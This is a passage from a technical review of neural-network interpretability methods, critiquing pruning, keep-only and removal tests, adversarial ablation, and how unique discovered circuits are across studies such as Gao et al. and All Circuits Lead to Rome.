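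Even so, C serves both behaviours. A double dissociation shows that T and U depend on the two sets to different degrees, but not that the network has a separate module for each. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) demonstrates this with an artificial network that read words by converting their letters into a meaning and the meaning into a pronunciation. One group of connections produced a rough meaning, and another, the clean-up pathway, pulled it towards the nearest meaning the network had learned. Damage to the first group impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, and severe damage to the clean-up pathway did the reverse.

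The dissociation reflected a real difference in function between the two groups of connections, but both groups processed every word, so neither was a module for concrete or abstract words. Concrete words had more semantic features in this network and therefore benefited more from the clean-up. Plaut also found that lesions of the same size in the same place could have quite different effects, depending on which connections they happened to remove. Comparing two individual lesions could therefore suggest a dissociation that would disappear when averaged over many such lesions. This is a reason for a pruning study to repeat the removal with several versions of each set.

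In Jonas and Kording's microprocessor, losing one transistor could stop only *Donkey Kong*, and losing another could stop only *Space Invaders*. That would be an even cleaner, textbook dissociation, yet the chip has no part devoted to either game. Presumably each game uses a slightly different selection of the same basic operations, so a fault in one operation can stop one game and spare another.

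### Subnetworks for personalities

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim of specificity in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*. They give a language model a small set of texts typical of a personality, score each weight with Wanda's rule or a refinement of it, and keep the highest-scoring weights for each unit. In their main personality test, they remove 60% of the weights and give the pruned model a questionnaire based on the Myers–Briggs types, which describe a person by four pairs of traits, such as introverted or extraverted. The team notes that the questionnaire is not a validated psychological test. With their better scoring method, 75% of attempts to produce a chosen type succeeded.

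The masks do seem to change how the model answers, but the evidence that they isolate a subnetwork for each personality is much weaker. Masks for opposite traits differed by only 0.75% to 1.34% on average. The introverted and extraverted subnetworks are therefore almost identical, and whatever makes one introverted must lie in the small difference or in how it interacts with the rest. A natural control would be a mask from ordinary text with the same number of weights, or one with a random 1% of its choices changed. Ye and colleagues report neither, and they ran the experiments with a single random seed. Without such controls, we can't rule out that some of the change in personality comes from removing most of the network's weights.

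They also developed a contrastive method that assigns weights to one of two opposing personalities, and tested it on whether a model picks answers that favour gaining power or wealth. On the power questions, Llama-2-13B's accuracy was 52.0% with the ordinary method and 56.5% with the contrastive one. Guessing between the two answers would get 50%. The scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions and a random error of about 3.5 points, so 56.5% is not clearly better than chance. The wealth result (up to 66.0%) is more convincing. The contrastive masks also overlap less, but this isn't evidence of separate mechanisms, because the method is designed to separate the masks.

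The team tested other behaviours with two general benchmarks. With the more damaging of two methods, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 37.8% to 36.2% on academic questions and from 67.5% to 65.3% on choosing a sensible continuation of a text. These results make a general collapse unlikely, but we can't conclude from them that a mask for introversion affects introversion and little else. The most closely related behaviours are the other three pairs of traits, and one of the team's experiments is relevant to those.

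The unpruned Llama-3-8B answers as an ENFJ (extraverted, intuitive, feeling, judging). The team applied a mask for INFP (introverted, intuitive, feeling, perceiving), then restored the missing weights in one matrix at a time.

| Weights restored | Introverted / extraverted | Sensing / intuitive | Thinking / feeling | Perceiving / judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 / 2 | 4 / 16 | 3 / 17 | 15 / 4 |
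| One feed-forward matrix, layer 3 | 9 / 5 | 8 / 12 | 9 / 11 | 6 / 13 |
| One feed-forward matrix, layer 25 | 10 / 4 | 5 / 15 | 4 / 16 | 9 / 10 |

Ye and colleagues interpret this as revealing the exact sites that implement the personality, with layer 3 affecting thinking and feeling and layer 25 affecting perceiving and judging. But restoring the matrix in layer 3 moved all four scores, including those for the two pairs on which INFP and ENFJ agree, and it moved perceiving and judging further than restoring the matrix in layer 25 did. The shared pairs could shift somewhat if the original model expressed those traits less strongly, but the result looks more like a general disturbance of the model's answers than the removal of one trait. The layer 25 result is more selective, since it mainly changed one pair. To show that this effect is specific, the team would need to restore other matrices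 of the same size in nearby layers and test the same matrix with masks for other personalities.

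## Keeping only the selected parts, and how a small subnetwork can mislead

Ye and colleagues evaluated their personality subnetworks by switching off all the other weights and questioning the remaining model. This keep-only test can disagree completely with a removal test on the same parts. A search for parts that pass the keep-only test can also succeed when the full network produces the behaviour in a different way.

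### Why the two tests disagree

In the three-unit example, exact removal ranks C first, but keeping only C preserves just 20% of the evidence for T. Keeping only A preserves 80%, even though A's removal score is zero.

| Set | Loss from removing the set | Evidence from the set alone |
|---|---|---|
| C | 20% | 20% |
| A | 0% | 80% |
| A and B | 80% | 80% |
| A and C | 20% | 100% |

A and C together reproduce T exactly, yet removing both costs the full model only 20%, because B is still there.

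Let v(S) be the evidence when only the parts in S are on, with no evidence when everything is off. Then

keep-only result = v(S)

removal loss = v(all parts) − v(all parts except S)

The removal test on a set is therefore a keep-only test on everything else. The two tests give the set equal results when its contribution and that of the rest add up. The set looks better in the keep-only test if it and the rest duplicate each other, as A does, and worse if they depend on each other. For example, if the evidence were A × B, removing A would destroy the behaviour, but A alone would not produce it. The weights that Orgad and colleagues found are more like this, because they are necessary but not sufficient for harmful answers.

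A subnetwork can also outperform the full network by leaving out a part that opposes the behaviour. The evidence for T is 1.5 in the full model, which includes the opposing unit D, and 2.5 with A and C alone.

Parts that cancel out cause a worse problem. Imagine two more units, E and F, that are always on. E adds 3 to the evidence for another behaviour, V, and F subtracts 3. The full model never does V, but someone looking for a V circuit can keep E and drop F, which leaves the evidence for V at 3. E alone then passes the keep-only test for a behaviour the model doesn't have. The cancellation is easy to spot with two units, but a large network contains an enormous number of combinations of units, and mask training can search them for whatever lowers the loss.

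### Masks on untrained networks

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, showed that a mask, which deletes some weights and leaves the others unchanged, can by itself raise the accuracy of an image classifier with random weights well above chance. They trained a copy of the network, noted which weights ended up largest, and kept only those weights in the untrained original. Its accuracy on handwritten digits rose from about 10%, which is chance, to nearly 40%.

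Zhou and colleagues then trained the masks directly and left the weights at their random values. The best masked networks classified 95.3% of digits correctly and 65.4% of small colour photographs in ten categories. Training the weights in the ordinary way gave 97.7% and 75.4%. They concluded that masking is itself a kind of training.

The effect also appears on harder tasks. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, used ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They kept 30% of the 69 million weights in a random network. This subnetwork reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a trained network with about as many weights. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, found a similar effect in translation. They built every layer by applying a different mask to one random matrix.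 When they added trained word representations, the masked model reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one dataset.

Ramanujan and colleagues explain this by counting. If each subnetwork has some tiny chance q of being good at the task, the chance that none of S subnetworks is good is roughly

(1 − q)^S

S doubles with every weight added to the network, so this soon becomes negligible. Two of their results fit the explanation. Masks worked best when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, where the number of possible subnetworks is greatest. Widening the network also improved accuracy when the subnetwork stayed the same size.

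A random network has no mechanism for recognising digits, so in these cases the mask search must have built one. A high keep-only score from a learned mask therefore isn't enough on its own to show that the mechanism existed before the search.

It is less clear how far this applies to circuits. The masks above kept thousands or millions of weights, while a circuit may have a few dozen parts, so the search has much less freedom. But there are still more than 10⁸⁷ ways to pick 30 parts from 10,000, and the task for a typical circuit is only to choose between two words.

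### Small circuits in sparse models

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) make a good case for pruned circuits. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few enough connections for a person to trace.

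The team wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask that selects which "nodes" to keep, where a node is an individual neuron or one of the channels through which layers pass information. They trained the mask to minimise the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept, with discarded nodes fixed at their average value over the training data. The target loss was 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The resulting circuits in sparse models were about a sixteenth of the size of those in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

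The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Near the start of the network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark.

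Gao and colleagues also removed the circuits from the full models. This badly damaged performance on the tasks, so the selected nodes do matter in those models. But a circuit can contain important nodes and still misrepresent how they work together.

Their study of nested lists addresses this more directly. The circuit they found estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. This average shrinks as a list gets longer, so the team predicted that the full model would close long nested lists incorrectly. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list also caused errors, as the circuit implied. These successes would be hard to explain if the mechanism were an artifact of the search, because the predictions concerned the unpruned model on inputs unlike those used for pruning.

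This evidence covers few circuits. Gao and colleagues interpreted three by hand, chosen for their apparent simplicity, and spent roughly a day of a researcher's time on each. In the circuit for nested lists, they removed some redundant parts and rescaled two signals to compensate. The automatic procedure also adjusts the model's final outputs after pruning by refitting their scale and offset, and the team says it is unclear whether this is principled.

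They also report that, at every target loss, learned masks gave much smaller circuits than picking the top nodes by a gradient score. This could mean that the masks are better at finding the mechanism, or better at finding shortcuts.

### A circuit for a nonsense task

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* repeated the work on three tasks in English, and the main result mostly held up. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than an ordinary model, though on one task only two of them did. The circuits also looked interpretable.

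The researcher then tested whether pruning could find a circuit for something the model doesn't do. In the real task, the model reads a short clause about a named person and continues with "he" or "she". The nonsense version required "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

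The real behaviour needed fewer nodes, which is somewhat reassuring. The comparison also suggests a control for any keep-only result, which is to search for a circuit that produces a similarly difficult behaviour the model lacks and see how many nodes it needs. In this model, a 40-node circuit for a real pronoun task would be very weak evidence of a mechanism.

Circuits for real tasks also differed from the models they came from. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly to the person's name. The pruned circuit has no nodes for directing the head's attention, so the head averages evenly over the text instead. The circuit still works because its remaining nodes respond strongly to names and very weakly to everything else, so the average carries the same information.

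Some nodes changed roles. One responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the circuit. Another distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model. Someone who labelled these nodes by their behaviour in the circuit would therefore be wrong about what they do in the full model.

The circuits could also generalise differently. A simplified indirect-object task used prompts such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right pronoun matches the gender of the first name. Every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Only the first method works when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 89% of mixed-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it can't have relied only on the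 second name.

The researcher pruned this model 100 times from different random starts, and 77 of the circuits met the target loss. Many of those gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, as a circuit would if it chose the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name. This is partly due to the pruning prompts, on which that rule and the correct one give the same answers. Adding same-gender prompts would probably fix this error, but a researcher can't anticipate every rule that fits the examples.

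Unlike the original study, the replication replaced discarded nodes with zeros, because this usually gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages. The researcher later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, the pronoun task needed around 100 nodes. The failures are therefore evidence mainly against the replication's pruning method, and less against the circuits that Gao and colleagues published.

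The failures also don't show that sparse training is a mistake. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* tests whether people can understand single weights across the whole training distribution, without choosing parts for one task. One reason for this approach is that a part can have different functions on different inputs.

### Help from normalisation

The normalisation step before the final output, which also contributes to self-repair, may be part of the explanation. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 in the direction of the right answer, and unrelated activity has a size of 100. After normalisation, the nodes' total of 10 becomes 10/√(10² + 100²), or about 0.1. If pruning keeps only one of the ten nodes and reduces the unrelated activity to 10, the result is 1/√(1² + 10²), which is also about 0.1. The other nine nodes seem unnecessary, although each contributed as much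 as the one that stayed.

To prevent this, the researcher recorded the size used for normalisation in the full model and imposed it on the pruned one. In the example, the single node's contribution would then be only about 0.01. With this change, circuits were much larger at the same loss. They did better on same-gender prompts in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so normalisation can't be the whole problem. The comparison is uncertain because all 100 runs for each model used the same tuned settings, which may by chance have worked better for one model than for the other.

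The researcher also tried a more direct check, removing each node from the full model and counting how many of the 20 or so nodes whose removal did the most damage were in the circuit. All the circuits examined did poorly. The researcher doubted that this was strong evidence against them, because the missing nodes were active on most inputs without any clear pattern and might only have kept the network's activity in its normal range, much as a constant would. That explanation works better when nodes are set to zero than when they are set to their average, because replacing a constant with its average changes nothing.

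The researcher expected attribution graphs, a different way of drawing circuits, to be more faithful because their pruning doesn't directly optimise for the right answer. But many attribution graphs depend on cross-layer transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's computation as a small number of active features, and these can misrepresent that computation. In a toy model with a known mechanism, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that transcoders could rewrite a calculation with several successive steps as a sum of one-step calculations, which produced the same output but left out the intermediate steps.

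### Causal scrubbing

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter procedure from 2022. It makes two demands on an explanation:

1. If the explanation treats two values of a node as equivalent, swapping one for the other should not affect performance.
2. If the explanation treats a node as irrelevant, any value that the node takes on the training data should do equally well in its place.

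Suppose someone claims that a neuron does nothing except signal that a string opened with a double quotation mark. Under the first demand, the neuron's value on one such string should be interchangeable with its value on any other. A labelled circuit can pass the keep-only test and still fail this demand, because the keep-only test doesn't use the labels.

Gao and colleagues tried something similar by restricting each node to two values, which worked for some tasks but not all. One node in the nested-list circuit, for example, has three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, inside one list and inside two. They also found the second demand much harder to satisfy than a test with averages.

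They defend averages partly because putting a network in an unfamiliar state "should harm performance much more often than it helps". That is reasonable for a subnetwork chosen without regard to the result. However, a mask search compares many subnetworks and keeps those that score well, so it can pick out the rare cases in which the unfamiliar state helps. The nonsense circuit looks like one of these cases, although it relied on zeros rather than averages.

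Values from a matched input can hide a different kind of omission, because they keep whatever the two inputs share. In one of the Python tasks, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so a circuit can pass even if it leaves out the nodes that copy that name.

### Worst-case removal

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* develops a test that puts the discarded parts back in varying amounts. Each part has an importance g, which is 1 if the circuit needs it and 0 if not. The mask applied to the part is

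m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A part with g = 1 always stays fully on, while one with g = 0 can be on, off or anywhere in between. Setting every r to 0 gives the ordinary keep-only test, and setting every r to 1 restores the full network. Ideally, the behaviour should survive every combination of values.

In the three-unit example, A and C pass this test because turning B up or down leaves the evidence for T at 2.5. The false circuit for V fails because restoring F stops it from working. Any circuit for a behaviour that the full network lacks also fails, because the full network is one of the permitted combinations.

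A large network has too many combinations to try them all, so the team uses an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts the values of r to do as much damage as possible. They train the importances to withstand it. They split the weight matrices of a language model with 67 million parameters into about 39,000 simple pieces, called subcomponents, and applied the method to them. Roughly 10,000 of the subcomponents were in use.

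After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The team looked for the subcomponents behind this prediction, both with and without an adversary. They then measured the probability of "her" while treating the discarded subcomponents in three different ways.

| Search | Subcomponents kept | Discarded ones off | Random partial removal | Worst-case removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
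| Without adversary | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| With adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit looks excellent in a keep-only test, but four steps of adversarial optimisation reduce the probability it gives to "her" almost to zero. The circuit is small, has a plausible interpretation, and predicts "her" more confidently than the full model does. It also works on "The lady lost", so a new prompt of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. Random partial removal did not expose it either, and a search that used random removals without an adversary gave 14 subcomponents that failed just as badly.

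The team reports that circuits found without an adversary often score much better than the full model, reaching nearly 100% accuracy. One reason is that the circuit leaves out both the subcomponents that favour other words and those that counteract them. The six subcomponents can produce "her" when nothing competes with it, but they can't suppress the alternatives when the subcomponents that favour other words are restored.

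A score above the full model's is a warning, but it doesn't distinguish good circuits from bad ones. The 150-part circuit also gives "her" a probability of 1.000 when everything else is off. Both searches rewarded a high probability for the word, so nothing in either search kept it near the full model's 0.586. A search can instead reward agreement with all the full model's predictions, as Bhaskar and colleagues do when training their masks. This should make it less likely to select circuits that simply do the task better than the full model.

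A second example shows how keeping only the selected parts can make essential parts look useless. After "< u , v", the full model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547, and removing one group of attention subcomponents lowers this to 0.015. The same group belongs to a 158-part circuit that the team found using an adversary. When everything outside that circuit is off, removing the group leaves the probability at about 1.000. When the adversary controls the subcomponents outside the circuit, the same removal lowers the probability to 0.021, much closer to the full model's 0.015.

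The team thinks the problem probably affects any study that learns masks without an adversary, including much of the earlier work on circuits. Their examples make this plausible but don't measure how common the problem is. A mask that has to match a model's predictions on thousands of prompts has less freedom than one fitted to a single word in one prompt.

### How strong the adversary should be

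The stricter test matters most when someone wants to combine explanations. The team describes an extreme case in which a researcher invents a separate component for each training example, built to reproduce the model's output on that example alone. Every component passes the keep-only test, but the collection is only a lookup table and reveals nothing about how the model works. The stricter test also requires that turning the other components partly or fully on doesn't change the output. If two circuits pass it, they can be combined and will still work on the inputs that each one explained.

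An unrestricted adversary, however, would reject good explanations. Suppose 10,000 irrelevant parts each push the output up or down by 0.01 at random. Together they usually move it by about 1, because most of the pushes cancel. An adversary that keeps only the upward pushes can move it by about 50. The parts would look important even though no ordinary input produces that combination of pushes.

When evaluating the whole set of subcomponents, the team therefore makes the adversary use the same values of r for every text in a batch, so it can't tune them to the noise in one text. With a single prompt there is no batch, so the team lets the adversary control only the subcomponents already marked as active on that prompt and gives the rest random values.

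Even with the shared values, robustness depends on how long the adversary runs. The divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the partly ablated model was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. The single-prompt tests used only four steps, so the 150-part circuit's probability of 0.443 would probably fall under a longer attack. The team has not settled how much robustness is enough, but suggests judging it by the removals people expect to make, on the inputs they care about.

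## Repeating the search: is there one subnetwork or many?

In the three-unit example, the pair A and C passes even the worst-case removal test for T, but so does the pair B and C. The two pairs share only C, an overlap of 1/3. A researcher who found one pair would be wrong to call it "the circuit for T", even if all the measurements were correct.

To find out whether a subnetwork is unique, the researcher has to search again, first by repeating the original search under slightly different conditions and then by deliberately looking for an alternative. Removal and keep-only tests aren't enough, because they cover only the subnetwork already chosen.

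### Rerunning the search

A rerun can change the random seed, the examples or the wording of the prompts. Changing the seed shows how much the result depends on chance within the search. If mask training picks A or B at random, two runs agree half the time, and five runs all agree only one time in 16. Resampling the examples shows whether the scores are precise enough to support the selection, and rewording the prompts shows whether the parts handle more than one phrasing.

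Studies differ in what they vary when they change the random seed. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, tuned BERT on nine language tasks, five times each, with different random starting values for the final layer. They then removed the heads and feed-forward blocks with the lowest importance scores for as long as the model kept 90% of its performance. The surviving heads differed between seeds. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is complete, was between 0.15 and 0.32 across the five runs. Most heads had similarly low importance scores, so many of them could be removed with about equal success. The heads and blocks that survived with all five seeds formed a more stable core, which held 10% to 26% of the model's weights for most tasks. Keeping only this core lowered performance by about 10 points on average.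 But each seed also produced a different tuned model, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between models.

Méloux and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the model fixed. They ran EAP-IG repeatedly on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using three standard tasks. In one condition, they drew 100 bootstrap samples from the scoring set. In the others, they generated new datasets of the same kind or paraphrased the prompts.

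| What changed | Average overlap between circuits | Examples where circuit and full model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 44% |
| New dataset | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

They suggest, tentatively, that researchers should call a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. GPT-2 Small scored 1.00 on subject–verb agreement but 0.67 on the indirect-object task, and the two Llama models scored 0.39 and 0.34 on the latter. (In the sycophancy study, reruns on resampled examples shared 70% to 85% of their weights.)

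The gap between the first two rows is odd because a bootstrap sample should vary about as much as a new dataset of the same size. The two conditions probably differed in something else, such as the number of examples or the number of edges kept. For Llama-3.2-1B on the indirect-object task, the circuits' outputs differed from the model's on 66% of examples in the bootstrap condition and on 15% with new datasets.

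Finding a second subnetwork is evidence against uniqueness only if both subnetworks work, and many of these did not. When the team changed the scoring formula and other settings on the instruction-tuned Llama model, one indirect-object circuit had nine edges and the most typical one had six, but they shared only one edge, an overlap of 0.071. However, the circuits from every setting disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of examples. This shows that the search is unreliable in this case, but it doesn't show that the model has several mechanisms.

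Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability, in which no amount of data would single out one circuit. Better data can reduce instability. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of image models, found that circuits became steadily more stable as the number of examples grew. Circuits for the same task may also share a stable core of edges. Searches of GPT-2 Small with many different settings produced 330 circuits for a task about predicting a later year. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of these circuits, and the most common edge appeared in 91.5% of them.

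Circuits found with differently worded prompts can also overlap little because the model handles the prompts differently. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for one variant of a task often failed on another. In a task about which items in a text belong together, circuits for neighbouring positions in the text overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76, but those for the first and eighth positions overlapped by only 0.41. Wu and colleagues likewise found that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, and recommend searching for each one separately. If the model uses different mechanisms for two kinds of input, the behaviour was defined too broadly, and each kind could still have a unique subnetwork.

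High agreement between reruns doesn't establish uniqueness either. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 across 40 seeds and 100 image classes, using 1,000 random deletions in each run. This answers the complaint that circuits are irreproducible, but a search that breaks ties alphabetically would also return A and C every time, even though B and C would work too. A stable circuit may still be insufficient. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), circuits of whole components overlapped by 0.80 to 0.92 across three seeds, while their keep-only scores with zero as the replacement value ranged from 0.24 to 1.00.

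### Searching for an alternative

The more demanding test is to look for a subnetwork that avoids the parts already found. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* does this by training masks on the edges of GPT-2 Small with an extra penalty:

loss = task error + λ₁ × (open gates) + λ₂ × (success of the discarded edges) + λ₃ × (open gates on edges already used)

The third term pushes the search towards edges the task requires, and the last term pushes it away from the earlier subnetwork.

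The size of the overlap penalty can change which alternative the search finds. In the three-unit example, let the loss be the missing evidence for T, plus 0.1 for each open gate, plus μ for each unit reused from the first search. If the first search found A and C, the best alternative for a small μ is B and C, which keeps all the evidence. With two open gates and one reused unit, its loss is 0.2 + μ. B alone reuses nothing but loses 0.5 of the total evidence of 2.5, so its loss is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. It becomes the best choice once μ exceeds 0.4. An alternative with little overlap is therefore impressive only if it still performs well.

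On the indirect-object task, the team found one subnetwork with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289, and each chose the right name on every sentence. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%, while two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Across eight further tasks, on grammar and on completing the description of a Python function, pairs overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, with accuracies from 91.3% to 100%. Without the penalty, two runs of the indirect-object search from different random starts overlapped by 18.5%, so simply rerunning the search would have understated how different an alternative could be.

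The team then ran the search 20 times. They also repeated two other methods on the same task. ACDC has no random seed, but it tests the heads within a layer in order of their arbitrary index numbers, so the team shuffled that order. For Bhaskar and colleagues' learned masks, the team varied the seed and compared two training losses.

| Search | Replacement value | Average edges | Edges in every run | Edges in any run | Average accuracy |
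|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks, random starts | Zero | 987 | 20 | 6,560 | 99.95% |
| Masks, overlap penalty | Zero | 929 | 11 | 7,382 | 99.59% |
| ACDC, shuffled heads | Zero | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.5% |
| ACDC, shuffled heads | Corrupted input | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.75% |
| Bhaskar masks, task loss only | Corrupted input | 320 | 35 | 644 | 98.65% |
| Bhaskar masks, match all predictions | Corrupted input | 499 | 226 | 787 | 96.95% |

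The three-unit example shows why the testing order affects ACDC's result. If ACDC tests A first, removing A has no effect, so it removes A and then has to keep B. If it tests B first, it keeps A instead.

EAP always returns the same circuit for the same prompts, so the team repeated the search after changing only the names in the sentences, which should not affect how the task works. The circuits still differed, and they overlapped less as the team kept more edges. EAP's circuits also did relatively poorly on the task, so the differences are better evidence of a noisy ranking than of several working circuits.

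All 20 runs with the penalty share 11 edges, which is 0.15% of the edges used in at least one of them. This percentage can only fall as runs are added, because the set of shared edges can't grow and the set of used edges can't shrink. Comparing the overlap with chance is more informative. If every run picked 3% of the edges at random, the expected number common to all 20 would be practically zero, so 11 is far more than chance would produce.

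### Checking every subnetwork

In a small enough network, a researcher can test every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran each possible circuit on its own and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the units' activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit.

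When the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because less of the network was left unused, but the reduction stopped at about four gates.

These counts overstate the number of mechanisms. A perfect circuit with one harmless edge added is still perfect, so it is counted separately. In the three-unit example, the same procedure would count three perfect subnetworks for T: A and C, B and C, and all three units. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

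They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many. That network is still far from a language model, but *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of a small group of neurons in pre-trained language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Zero ablation and resampling gave completely different results for the same neurons, so the result of even an exhaustive search depends on the replacement value.

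### The subset-sum argument

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also gives a mathematical reason to expect alternative subnetworks in large models. Suppose a subnetwork's effect is the sum of fixed contributions from its edges. If six edges contribute 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, then 1 + 6, 2 + 5 and 3 + 4 all give 7, and no two of these pairs share an edge. A real subnetwork has to produce the right sums on many examples at once, but a large model also has vastly more subnetworks to choose from.

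The proof compares these two quantities. Let s be the number of edges kept, B the largest contribution of any edge to any output, and D the number of outputs to match (examples times scores per example). Every sum lies between −sB and sB. Dividing that range into steps of size δ gives at most about

K = (2sB/δ + 1)^D

distinguishable combinations of outputs. If there are more than K ways to choose s edges, at least two choices must fall into the same combination, so their outputs differ by at most δ. If there are enough choices per combination, two of them must also have little overlap. And if the model prefers its answer by a wide enough margin, a small difference in the outputs won't change which answer wins.

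The proof assumes that contributions add up in this way, which holds only for small changes to a network, but these subnetworks drop about 97% of the edges. Even A and B in the three-unit example don't add up, because of the cap. The counting also shows only that two subnetworks resemble each other, and both could be wrong. The proof assumes, without proving, that they are close to the full model.

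The guarantee also applies only to a small number of outputs. For subnetworks of 1,000 edges out of 32,500 that overlap by at most 10%, and whose outputs may differ by as much as the largest single contribution, the formula guarantees a pair only if there are about 26 outputs or fewer to match, such as one score on each of 26 sentences. Alternatives can exist with many more outputs, since real contributions are unlikely to be the worst case, but only experiments can show that they do.

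### Many mechanisms or many fragments?

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* interprets the alternative subnetworks as all being present and active when the model runs normally. Its experiments are also consistent with each subnetwork being a fragment of one distributed mechanism, just large enough to favour the right name when everything else is switched off.

One of their results is hard to reconcile with independent mechanisms. Removing the first indirect-object subnetwork from the full model lowers accuracy to 46.2%, slightly below guessing, even though it leaves 1,193 of the second subnetwork's 1,289 edges and every edge outside both. If the second were a complete mechanism running alongside the first, the model should still do fairly well. In the three-unit example, by contrast, removing A and C leaves B, which still supplies 80% of the evidence. The missing 96 edges may be crucial, or zeroing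 so many edges may have disrupted the rest. The search also rewarded subnetworks whose removal makes the model fail in this way.

The shared edges seem crucial. The 11 edges common to all 20 penalised subnetworks get over 90% of sentences right on their own. They include the three-edge chain described earlier, which gets 86.7% alone. When the team removed those three edges from the subnetworks they had found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they barred the search from using the three edges, it found no subnetwork with accuracy above 80%. So the hundreds of edges on which the subnetworks differ could not do the task without the few they share. This may be partly because one of the three edges carries the input into the first block, which many computations presumably need.

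The team replies that the chain is not needed once the task is split in two. The right name is mentioned first in half the sentences and second in the other half. For each half, they found sparse, accurate subnetworks that leave out all three edges. But a subnetwork found using only one half can succeed there by always choosing the first name, or always the second, without detecting which name is repeated. Testing each subnetwork on the other half would show whether it relies on this shortcut.

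The overlap between runs also depends on the search settings. With a loss that considers only the two names, the lowest overlap between any two of Bhaskar and colleagues' masks was 0.064. When the masks had to match the full model's predictions for every word, as the method normally requires, the minimum rose to 0.340, and 226 edges appeared in every run. These circuits were larger, but chance overlap at that size is below 0.01. The same change raised the minimum on the Python task from 0.109 to 0.344. ACDC's circuits also overlapped much more when removed edges carried values from a corrupted input instead of zeros. A loss that considers only the task, combined with zeros, probably allows many subnetworks that the intact model doesn't use, like the nonsense circuit in the previous section. Bhaskar and colleagues instead attribute the higher overlap to edges unrelated to the task, which the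 search keeps in order to match every prediction. Both explanations may be right, and an overlap of 0.340 is still far below what a single circuit would produce.

The overlap between subnetworks also depends on the size of the parts being compared. The pair that shared 4.1% of their edges shared 64.2% of their components, mainly because each used about 70% of the components in the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found a similar pattern across individual examples of a task: the heads and blocks were mostly the same from one example to the next, but the neurons were not. A claim that certain heads are involved can therefore be fairly stable even when a claim about the connections between them is not.

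Different parts of a model can also carry out the same algorithm. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed the Pythia family of language models through training on 300 billion tokens. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, while other heads took over its role. The team measured how much of the indirect-object behaviour passed through each step of the known algorithm, such as the step in which name movers copy the right name. The figures were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. They stayed stable while the heads changed, and were also high in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

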